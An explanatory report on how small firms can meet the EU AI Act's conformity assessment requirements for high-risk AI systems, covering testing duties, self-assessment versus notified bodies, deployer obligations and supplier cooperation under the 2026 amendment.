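# Can small firms meet AI conformity requirements without their own testing capacity?

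## What does the law require to be shown about an AI system, and which firms count as small?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a product law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, imposes few or no duties on most systems, and places its heaviest duties on a class in between, the high-risk AI systems. Anyone who wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU must first show that it meets requirements on accuracy, robustness, data, documentation and several other matters. This requires testing, which takes people, data and equipment that a large maker of medical scanners already has but a software firm of twelve people often does not. The question is whether such a firm can still meet the requirements by borrowing or buying what it lacks.

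### From legal requirement to CE mark

The Act works in much the same way as EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. *prEN 18286*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), places the Act within the "New Legislative Framework", the EU's common system for product safety. The legislature writes requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. The manufacturer puts the product through an assessment, signs a declaration that it conforms, and fixes the CE mark to it. Most products do not need a public authority's approval before sale. National market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale, and can ask for the product's file, order a correction or take the product off the market. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AI Act also requires the seller to enter the system in an EU database and to correct, withdraw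 or recall it if it stops conforming.

Suppose the firm of twelve sells software that ranks job applications. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, along with exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. An AI system can be classed as high-risk by two routes. The first is Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment. The second is Annex I, a list of existing product laws. This route applies when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires assessment by an outside body, as with surgical robots. The EU narrowed the second route in July 2026. Under the new Article 6, a component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety (*Digital Omnibus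 on AI*, 2026, an online copy of the amending law from the non-profit Future of Life Institute).

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The twelve-person firm is therefore the provider of the CV software even if a contractor wrote all the code. The article defines a deployer as an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as the supermarket chain that shortlists cashiers with it.

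Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements. For the CV software, that means checking the evidence on accuracy, data and the other requirements before the first sale. In some cases the provider does this alone, and in others it needs a notified body, an independent assessment body designated by a member state. A company that inspects a manufacturer's X-ray-reading software under EU law would be one. Under the European Commission's *Article 28*, each member state must have at least one notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor such bodies.

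Accreditation is different from this designation. A national accreditation body, such as Germany's DAkkS, attests that a laboratory or inspection company is competent for a given kind of work. Accreditation is not an approval of any AI system. A laboratory can be accredited for software testing and still have no power to issue a certificate under the AI Act.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. If the CV firm follows a cited standard on quality management, the presumption covers only its quality management, and the firm would still need other evidence that its rankings are accurate. Standards are voluntary, but a firm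 that doesn't use them has to work out and defend its own way of meeting the requirement, which is harder for a firm of twelve people than for a large one.

### What the provider has to show

The requirements for the system itself are in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 concerns the firm behind it. In plain words:

- **Risk management** (European Commission's *Article 9*): the provider must identify and reduce the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout its life, and must have test results before sale.
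- **Data** (European Commission's *Article 10*): the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- **Technical documentation** (European Commission's *Article 11*): before sale the provider must write a file that demonstrates how the system meets the requirements, and must then keep it up to date.
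- **Logs** (European Commission's *Article 12*): the system must be able to record events automatically for as long as it exists, so that people can trace how it behaved.
- **Instructions** (European Commission's *Article 13*): the deployer must receive clear information on what the system is for, how accurate it proved in testing, what its limits are and what hardware it needs.
- **Human oversight** (Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*): the design must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
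- **Performance** (European Commission's *Article 15*): the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and hold it consistently over its life.
- **Quality management** (European Commission's *Article 17*): the provider must have written procedures for thirteen matters, among them design, testing, data, record-keeping, incident reports and the responsibilities of staff.

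Article 15, which bears most directly on testing, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no pass mark. The provider chooses a measure of accuracy, tests the system, and declares the measure and the result in the instructions for use. The choice of measure matters because a single overall percentage would hide differences in how the system treats different groups. Software that ranks most applications sensibly may still reject good applicants from one group far more often than from another.

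Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when inputs contain errors, conditions change or someone tries to mislead it. For CV software, ordinary problems might include a badly scanned page, an unusual layout or a foreign diploma. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that it reinforces its own biases. CV software could do this by learning from hiring decisions that its own rankings influenced.

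The cybersecurity part covers attacks specific to AI. An attacker may tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or with a ready-made component that the developer builds into the system (model poisoning). An attacker may also use an adversarial example, which is an input designed to cause a mistake, such as a CV with invisible text meant to raise its ranking. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against attacks that extract confidential information.

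Article 15 does not specify how much of this is enough, and leaves the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and methods of measurement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on these two requirements. The open wording allows a small firm to run a modest test programme for a modest system, but someone has to be able to argue that the programme was appropriate, and the firm may not have that expertise.

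### Which firms count as small

The Act applies the same requirements to every provider of a high-risk system, whatever its size, though smaller firms get lighter treatment, such as a simplified form for the technical documentation. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), takes its size classes from two Commission recommendations. Recommendation 2003/361/EC defines micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099 defines the next class up, small mid-caps.

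| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

To count as an SME, a firm must stay within the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits. It generally has to include the staff and finances of companies that control it or that it controls, so a twelve-person subsidiary of a large group is not an SME.

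The legislature included small mid-caps because they face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and so that a firm that outgrows the SME class would not immediately become subject to the rules for large companies. Below, "small firm" means an SME unless otherwise stated. These size classes are at best a rough guide to testing capacity. A firm of eight machine-learning researchers may be well able to test its own product, while a manufacturer with 240 employees that has just added its first AI component may have nobody who can.

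### When the duties begin, and why the EU postponed them

Under the 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems begin on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), such as the CV software;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product (Annex I), such as the surgical robot.

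The first date is sixteen months later than in the original Act, and the second is twelve months later. The European Union explained the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law. The standards were late, and so was the guidance and common specifications that might have been used instead. Member states had also been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The legislature concluded that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping to August 2026 risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

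The recitals' claim about standards is easy to verify. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The recitals' claim about costs is a judgement, and they give no figure for it. They also don't present the delay as a response to small firms' lack of laboratories or test staff. The missing pieces they describe were public, and firms of every size were waiting for them.

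A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The CV firm could therefore launch in 2027 and stay outside the rules for a time. How long is uncertain, because software firms revise their products constantly and a significant design change triggers all the duties, including conformity assessment. For high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

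Neither starting date has arrived, so no one has yet observed small firms complying with these rules. Evidence on how they will behave comes from forecasts, surveys, pilot projects and the record of older product laws.

### What "own testing capacity" consists of

A firm can test a system itself if it has staff, data, computing power and a method. It may have some of these and lack others, and finding each is a different task.

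Staff means people who can design a test, run it and interpret the result. The CV firm's developers may well be able to measure overall accuracy, but they would need other skills to attack their own model or judge whether a difference between two groups of applicants is more than chance. Article 17 requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of management and staff, including for testing. This must be in proportion to the firm's size, but still as rigorous as compliance requires.

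Test data are probably the hardest part to obtain. The European Commission defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system before sale, so a firm cannot reuse the examples that trained the model. The test data must also suit the people and setting for which the provider intends the system. A firm whose past customers were all Dutch banks has little data for testing how its software ranks applicants for jobs in Polish warehouses. The quality rules in Article 10 apply to test data even when a system involves no model training.

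Checks for bias may need sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health. The 2026 amendment allows providers to process such data for this purpose where nothing else will work, but one condition is that no other party receives or can access the data. That is hard to reconcile with sending the data to an outside laboratory, the obvious option for a small firm.

Computing means the machines that run the tests. The requirements set no minimum, and the need varies widely between systems. A model that ranks CVs may run on an office computer, while repeated attacks on a large image or language model can require rented hardware.

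Lastly, method means knowing what to measure and what result is good enough. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" the provider has defined beforehand. For instance, a firm might decide that the software may wrongly reject no more than a certain share of qualified applicants, with a stated degree of confidence. Setting the threshold first stops a firm from declaring whatever result it gets to be sufficient. It also means that a firm cannot simply hand its system to a tester and ask whether it is good enough.

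### Who is responsible, who tests, and who checks

Discussion of small firms and the AI Act often runs together three questions that have separate answers.

A firm that sells an AI system under its own name is the provider and is legally responsible for it. A contract with a laboratory does not transfer that responsibility.

The Act is much less strict about who does the testing. Under Article 9, high-risk systems "shall be tested", but the article does not specify by whom. The provider must ensure that the testing happens and meets the conditions, but nothing in the article requires the firm to do the work on its own premises with its own employees, and a small firm without testing capacity depends on this flexibility.

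Who checks compliance depends on the kind of system. Under Article 43, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of most Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, check their own work without a notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes this check as largely a review of the provider's own quality management system and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and documentation instead. Both procedures start from documentation that should already include test results. A small firm therefore needs tests whether or not a notified body is involved, and cannot count on that body to supply them.

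The CV firm might pay a university laboratory to test its software, check the results itself and remain liable for the product. A maker of X-ray software might do all its own testing and still need a notified body's certificate before it can sell the software. After the sale, a market surveillance authority can ask either firm for the evidence.

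## Who carries out the conformity assessment?

For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For some biometric systems and many regulated products, a notified body must also examine the system. Under Article 43, the procedure depends on what the system does or which product it belongs to, regardless of the provider's size.

### The routes in Article 43

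Points 2 to 8 of the eight in Annex III cover AI systems used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Providers of these systems must use internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, which in the European Commission's text of Article 43 "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A small firm that wants a notified body's certificate for its credit-scoring software therefore cannot get one under the Act.

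The Commission can move any of these uses from internal control to the notified-body procedure, wholly or in part, without new legislation. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Point 1 covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or recognise their emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and Annex VII, the procedure with a notified body. The same choice is open to a provider that has fully applied common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission adopts where standards are missing or inadequate. A provider that has applied the standards only in part, or has none to apply, must use Annex VII. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system that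 records staff attendance by biometric recognition. Its provider needs a notified body if it has not applied the standards.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported that all but one of the main standards were still working drafts in early 2026. Until the EU cites finished standards or adopts common specifications, providers of biometric systems cannot use the self-assessment option in practice.

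A biometric provider can normally pick any notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. The 2026 amendment, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of any third-party assessment of a system that a firm builds on its own general-purpose AI model, though few small firms build such models. The AI Office delegates the work to a notified body, at the provider's expense.

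Products covered by a law in Section A of Annex I follow that law's conformity assessment procedure, which also takes in the AI requirements. If a system is part of such a product and is also listed in Annex III, that procedure still applies. According to AESIA's guide, which predates the amendment, lifts and cableways always need a notified body, while toys need one only if the manufacturer has not fully applied the toy standards. Under most of the other laws, whether a notified body is needed depends on the product.

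Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains an AI safety component can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. A small toy maker that has always assessed its own toys would therefore need a notified body if it added such a component while the AI standards were still missing.

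The AI Act's conformity assessment rules no longer apply to machinery, because the amendment moved it to Section B of Annex I, which already contained cars and aircraft and is exempt from those rules. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A small robot maker may still need a notified body, because the Machinery Regulation already requires one for machines in which self-evolving, machine-learning behaviour ensures a safety function.

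### The steps of Annex VI and Annex VII

Both conformity assessment procedures cover the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Under Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, the provider does all the checks itself, while under the European Commission's text of Annex VII, the notified body makes the decisions.

| Step | Internal control (Annex VI) | With a notified body (Annex VII) |
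|---|---|---|
| Application | None | The provider applies for assessment of its quality management system and its technical documentation |
| Quality management system | The provider verifies that it meets Article 17 | The notified body assesses it against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it to assess whether the system meets the requirements | The notified body examines it and can demand data, evidence and further tests |
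| Design, development and monitoring after sale | The provider verifies that they match the documentation | The notified body assesses the procedures for them and can enter the premises where the work takes place |
| Outcome | The provider declares that the system conforms | The notified body issues a certificate or refuses it with reasons |
| Afterwards | No audits by an outside body | Periodic audits, sometimes with new tests |

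AESIA advises providers that some requirements in an Annex VI assessment call for trials and tests of the system as well as document checks, although the annex itself reads like a review of paperwork. AESIA also advises firms to record whatever they do and to give the work to qualified people who know the system. Annex VI does not require these people to be different from the ones who built it, and in a firm of twelve they will probably be the same.

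Under points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII, a firm without testing capacity has little reason to expect a notified body to do its testing. The notified body starts with the technical documentation that the provider has written and, where relevant, looks at the data used for training, validation and testing. If the evidence is insufficient, it can tell the provider to supply more or to run further tests. If the provider's tests still do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed.

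A notified body runs its own tests to make up for weak evidence, and a firm with no test results has little to submit. AESIA notes that notified bodies often decline an application at the outset because they can see that the product would fail. A firm that fails the full assessment must change the system or its documentation before it applies again. If the problem lies in the training data, Annex VII requires the firm to retrain the model before reapplying.

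### A CV-screening tool

Software that screens CVs and ranks candidates falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, as Nannini and colleagues explain, so the twelve-person firm uses internal control. It checks that its quality management system covers the thirteen matters in Article 17. It then checks the documentation against each requirement and confirms that the product was developed, and will be monitored, as the documentation describes. It can then sign the declaration and sell the product. Nobody outside the firm has to see the evidence before the first sale, and Annex VI contains no guidance on when a test result is good enough.

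The firm may have to repeat the assessment when it updates the product. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Any such change requires a new assessment. A firm that releases updates every month therefore has good reason to describe its likely changes in the original file. Under internal control, a repeat mainly takes the firm's own time. A provider with a notified body's certificate must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

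### An emotion recognition tool

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a self-assessment of a facial emotion recognition tool. The tool came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and the film changes with the viewer's emotions. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It covers six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time.

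Nobody was still developing the original software, so the team rebuilt its model to be able to change it. The model chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right for about 54% of the validation images. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so this might have passed as tolerable for an art installation. Closer testing then showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. This was not apparent from the accuracy figure in the documentation. The images also had no labels for sex, age or race, so nobody could have checked the tool for fairness.

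The team added labels and a third set of images, built a much larger model and trained it again. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the required minimum of 60%. Confidence rose to 79%. The team counted this as an improvement in reliability, but confidence that exceeds accuracy can indicate an overconfident model.

The fairness results depended more on judgement. The tool was right for about 70% of women and 66% of men, and the largest gap between racial groups was just under 8 percentage points. The researchers considered both gaps acceptable. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers did not fix this because they could find no more training images of older people, and because older people were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that other uses would require a solution. A commercial provider under internal control has similar room to decide which gap is acceptable,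 but also has a commercial interest in the decision.

The study covers one system, assessed by researchers who had no customers waiting for it. It shows that self-assessment can find serious faults if the people doing it go beyond the existing documentation and know which further measures to try. It does not show legal compliance because, as Autischer and colleagues point out, the catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and a provider would also need a quality management system, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment.

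Emotion recognition falls under the biometrics point of Annex III, so without standards to apply, a firm selling this tool would need a notified body and could not rely on self-assessment. The firm also could not sell the tool for use in workplaces or education, except for medical or safety purposes, because the Act has banned such uses since February 2025.

### AI in a regulated product

The product laws in Annex I differ widely in what they require a notified body to examine. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) goes through them law by law and tabulates which assessment procedures, alone or in combination, a manufacturer may use for each product category. All four authors work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but the article is not an official DAkkS position.

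Most of the procedures come from a common EU set of "modules", lettered A to H. In module B, for example, a notified body examines the design of a product type. In module F, the products themselves are verified, and in module H, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system. A variant, H1, adds an examination of the design. Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors H1, but Jacobs and colleagues found that only the product laws on lifts and cableways offer that module. Modules B, C, F and G, which many of the laws offer, do not require an audit of the quality management system.

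Suppose a small firm makes a camera unit that detects a fallen passenger on a chairlift and stops the lift. Cableway law lets the firm choose between several procedures, and it might combine modules B and F. The notified body would examine the design and the finished units, but those modules would not require it to ask how the firm retrains its model, who approves a new version or what happens when an operator reports a missed fall.

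Jacobs and colleagues regard this as a serious gap for AI. A system that keeps learning can get worse after the inspection, and a model that nobody can fully explain may behave in ways that a single inspection does not reveal. They conclude that an assessment must cover both the system and the organisation behind it, and must continue while the system is in use. They find the reverse problem in the Commission's November 2025 proposal for what became the 2026 amendment. The proposal would have added an assessment of the quality management system but removed the AI Act's own technical checks. Under module H, a notified body could then have approved the organisation without testing the AI system.

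The legislature avoided that outcome. The final Article 43(3), in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, contains both kinds of check.

| Version of Article 43(3) | Does it add an assessment of the quality management system? | Does it add checks of the AI system's documentation, data and tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | Yes | No |
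| Final amendment, 2026 | Yes, with periodic audits | Yes |

The notified body will now also assess the chairlift firm's quality management system and return for audits. The firm can include the AI procedures in a quality system that its product law already requires. But a small manufacturer that chose a product-based procedure because it had no formal quality system will have to build one. The amended article also keeps the harmonised-standards option for products such as toys, but does not specify who assesses the quality system when a manufacturer uses that option.

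Another criticism still stands. AI in a Section A product is high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessment, and most of these laws were written before anyone considered AI components. A product that becomes more dangerous because of its AI can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, as can AI in most custom-made medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues also discuss products whose need for a notified body depends on whether the manufacturer follows standards. Read literally, the Act might not count AI in these products as high-risk. They argue that such AI should count, and the amendment supports their view because it treats the standards option as available for products that contain high-risk AI.

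### How many systems need a notified body

Legal categories are easier to count than AI systems. Seven of the eight points in Annex III require only internal control. Eleven product laws remain in Section A of Annex I, and most of them require a notified body only for some products. Jacobs and colleagues mapped product categories but did not count the AI systems in each, so their table cannot be used to calculate what percentage of systems are high-risk or need a notified body.

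Any such percentage would also change once the EU has cited a full set of AI standards, because biometric providers and some manufacturers will then be able to switch to self-assessment. The total depends too on how many providers rely on an exemption in Article 6, which says that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

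### The dispute over self-assessment

One objection to internal control is that the provider profits from a favourable result. A small firm also may not know what it has failed to test. For example, the first accuracy figure for the emotion recognition tool was correct, and a team that stopped there would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only a one-time check of the quality management system, with no outside audits afterwards. Their employer accredits the bodies that would gain work from more third-party assessment, but anyone can confirm this point in the text of Annex VI.

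Defenders of self-assessment can argue that an outside assessment is less independent than it sounds, because the notified body relies heavily on evidence from the provider, which is also its paying customer. Several legal scholars have criticised this commercial relationship. Self-assessment also spares a small firm the application, the fee and the wait. A market surveillance authority can still demand the firm's file at any time. A CE mark also does not protect a firm from product liability claims, as Jacobs and colleagues warn, so a provider that tests carelessly may still have to pay for the resulting harm.

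Neither procedure applies to AI systems yet, so nobody can compare their results. Relying on later scrutiny works only as well as the authorities' inspections, and the threat of liability works only on firms that understand their own risks. For a firm without testing capacity, internal control is the easier way to the market, but it is also less likely to reveal inadequate tests before customers start using the product.

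## What must a small firm do if it only uses or adapts someone else's AI system?

The provider of a high-risk AI system carries out the conformity assessment, not the deployer, which only uses the system. The deployer has fewer duties, and they require organisation more than testing. But some ordinary ways of adapting a bought system turn a deployer into a provider, and a small firm may not notice when that happens.

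### What a deployer has to do

Suppose a hotel with 40 employees buys CV-ranking software from the firm of twelve. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, part of the Commission's help site for the Act, lists the hotel's duties.

| Duty | What the hotel would do | Does it need testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Use the software only as the provider describes | No |
| Human oversight | Give a trained manager the authority and support to oversee the rankings | No |
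| Input data | Make sure that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative | It must check the data, but not the system |
| Monitoring | Watch how the software performs, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if it may be dangerous | No formal tests, but someone must be able to recognise a problem |
| Logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
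| Information | Tell applicants about the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on staff | No |

None of these duties requires the hotel to measure the software's accuracy or compare its results for men and women. Monitoring comes closest, but it is hard for a small deployer to do well. A hotel that hires thirty people a year will probably never see enough applicants from any one group to notice that the software ranks that group too low. The provider is more likely to notice if all its customers report what they see.

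The hotel may test for bias, but the 2026 amendment does not require it to. The amendment lets deployers process sensitive data for such tests under the same strict conditions as providers because, according to the recitals, a deployer's own actions can also cause bias. Every deployer must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

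Deployers may still fall short on records. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on readiness assessments of about a dozen organisations, many of which assumed compliance was the vendor's job. Few had written down why they considered a system high-risk or not. People asked to name their AI systems would list three or four, and then someone from human resources would mention a screening tool on trial. Sharma gives no counts for these findings and does not report how many of the organisations were small, so they are one practitioner's impressions. But the gaps all concern records and responsibilities, which a firm can fix without a laboratory.

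### Which deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights

Some deployers must also assess how their use of a system could affect people's fundamental rights. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must do this before they first use an Annex III system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. So must any deployer that uses high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or assess people for life or health insurance.

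The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of areas where private firms may provide public services. A private school with 30 staff that marks exams with AI would therefore probably have to do the assessment. A small online lender probably would too, but the hotel would not.

The deployer describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them. It also describes who will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong. It does not have to run tests, because it can take the technical information from the provider's instructions. It may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or one by the provider. The 2026 amendment also lets it refer to a data protection impact assessment that covers the same points. It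 must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office has to develop.

### How a user becomes a provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three cases in which a user takes on all the duties of a provider. The first is when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although the user and the original provider can allocate the duties differently by contract. The second is when it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the third is when it uses a system for a high-risk purpose that was not high-risk before. Under a separate rule for manufacturers, a small lift maker that buys an AI safety component and sells it in its lifts under its own name is the provider of that component.

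Substantial modification is the hardest of these to recognise. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee them.

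It is less clear whether smaller changes would make the retailer the provider. The retailer might retrain the tool on its last twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Even a change of settings could alter the risks while the code stays the same. Much depends on which changes the provider foresaw in its assessment, and Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define these. A small customer should therefore ask which settings the assessment covers before it changes them. If it does become the provider and has to repeat the conformity assessment, general EU guidance on product rules allows it to skip tests of anything the modification did not affect.

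### A recruitment agency builds a ranking tool

Suppose a recruitment agency with 15 employees licenses a general-purpose AI system, a chat assistant that can do many kinds of work. The agency's only developer writes a small program that sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a fixed set of instructions over the internet. The system returns a ranked shortlist, with reasons for each candidate's position. Nobody at the agency has trained or altered an AI model.

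The agency is still the provider of a high-risk AI system. Schnurr reaches this conclusion in an almost identical case, because the firm has given the general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. The agency does not sell the tool, but the Act also covers a system that a firm puts into service for its own use. The tool also remains high-risk if a recruiter reads every shortlist. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission does not accept human review as a reason to take a system out of the high-risk class.

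The agency is therefore both provider and deployer. It can use internal control, but it needs a quality management system, technical documentation and test results for a tool that its developer may have written in a week. If its recruiters ranked candidates themselves and used the chat assistant only to summarise CVs, it would be less clear whether the agency was the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into such providers.

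The agency can do some of the testing without the supplier's help, for example by running the tool on old applications and comparing the shortlists with the judgement of experienced recruiters. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, accepts that a provider can in principle test the performance of a finished system independently. But the agency cannot easily find out why the tool fails on certain CVs, what data the underlying model learned from or which weaknesses the supplier already knows about. It can log what it sends and receives, but firms that use a model over the internet typically cannot see the supplier's logs.

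The supplier may also replace the underlying model with a newer version, which could change the rankings considerably. The agency may then need a new assessment, unless it planned for this change in its first one. Either way, it would have to repeat its tests to know whether its declared accuracy was still correct.

### What the supplier owes the agency

The original Act already required a supplier to cooperate with a firm that becomes a provider under Article 25(1). The 2026 amendment specifies what this includes. Under Article 25(2), the supplier must, where relevant, provide:

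- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the agency, this could mean learning that the system handles scanned CVs badly, or getting access to an unchanging version of the model for long enough to finish its tests.

Article 25(4) applies more widely. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it must specify in a written agreement what information, access and help the provider will get. The amendment added AI models to this list by name, which matters to an agency that develops its own new system directly on a model rather than on a finished AI system. On a plain reading, the agency would have to rely on paragraph 4, since paragraph 2 concerns the provider of an earlier AI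 system.

Paragraph 2 does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An agency that makes the change anyway is still the provider, but it has no right to the documentation and may be in breach of its contract. Paragraph 4 does not apply to tools, services, processes and components, other than general-purpose models, that their makers offer to the public under a free and open-source licence. The maker of an openly licensed general-purpose model is therefore still covered, but an agency that simply downloads the model may find it hard to get anyone to sign an agreement.

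The exception for excluded uses may become the norm. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) for comment in May 2026. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, the draft treats high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the supplier presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's marketing promotes them. A supplier that wants to keep its chat assistant out of the high-risk class therefore has a strong reason to exclude recruitment in all its materials, which would also release it from having to help the agency under paragraph 2.

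Breaches of the duties in Article 25(2) and (4) can now lead to fines. The amendment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds these duties to the list in Article 99(4). Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 99 penalties fines deployer guide* gives the maximum fine for that list as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The agency could be fined too, because the duty to make a written agreement falls on both parties, so a small provider whose supplier refuses to sign may itself be in breach.

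### Can a small customer enforce these rights?

Nobody has tried yet, because the duties for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. The agency could complain to a market surveillance authority, and the threat of a fine gives the authority some leverage. But an investigation may take months, and the agency needs the documentation before it can start using its tool.

A supplier also has grounds for giving less than the agency wants. It owes only "necessary" information and "reasonably expected" access, and the Act defines neither term. It can also invoke trade secrets. According to Schnurr, these may include the product's performance results, which the agency might need to show that its own tool is accurate. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify sensitive information on the customer's behalf. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this, so the parties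 would have to arrange it by contract.

The agency may not even have a contract with the company that made the model. If it buys access through a cloud service, its contract is with the cloud company, and it may not know who else supplied parts of the system. Schnurr proposes passing information down the chain of existing contracts, with each company getting what it needs from its own supplier. The agency wouldn't have to negotiate with companies it doesn't deal with, but what it learns would depend on contracts it has never seen.

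Schnurr would also narrow the suppliers' duties. Article 25(4) would bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and they could rule out high-risk use in their terms, as they already can under paragraph 2. Schnurr argues that suppliers might otherwise face many speculative requests or withdraw their products from high-risk uses altogether. A small customer would lose much of what the amendment has just given it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, although its publisher, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, states that they bear no responsibility for the contents.

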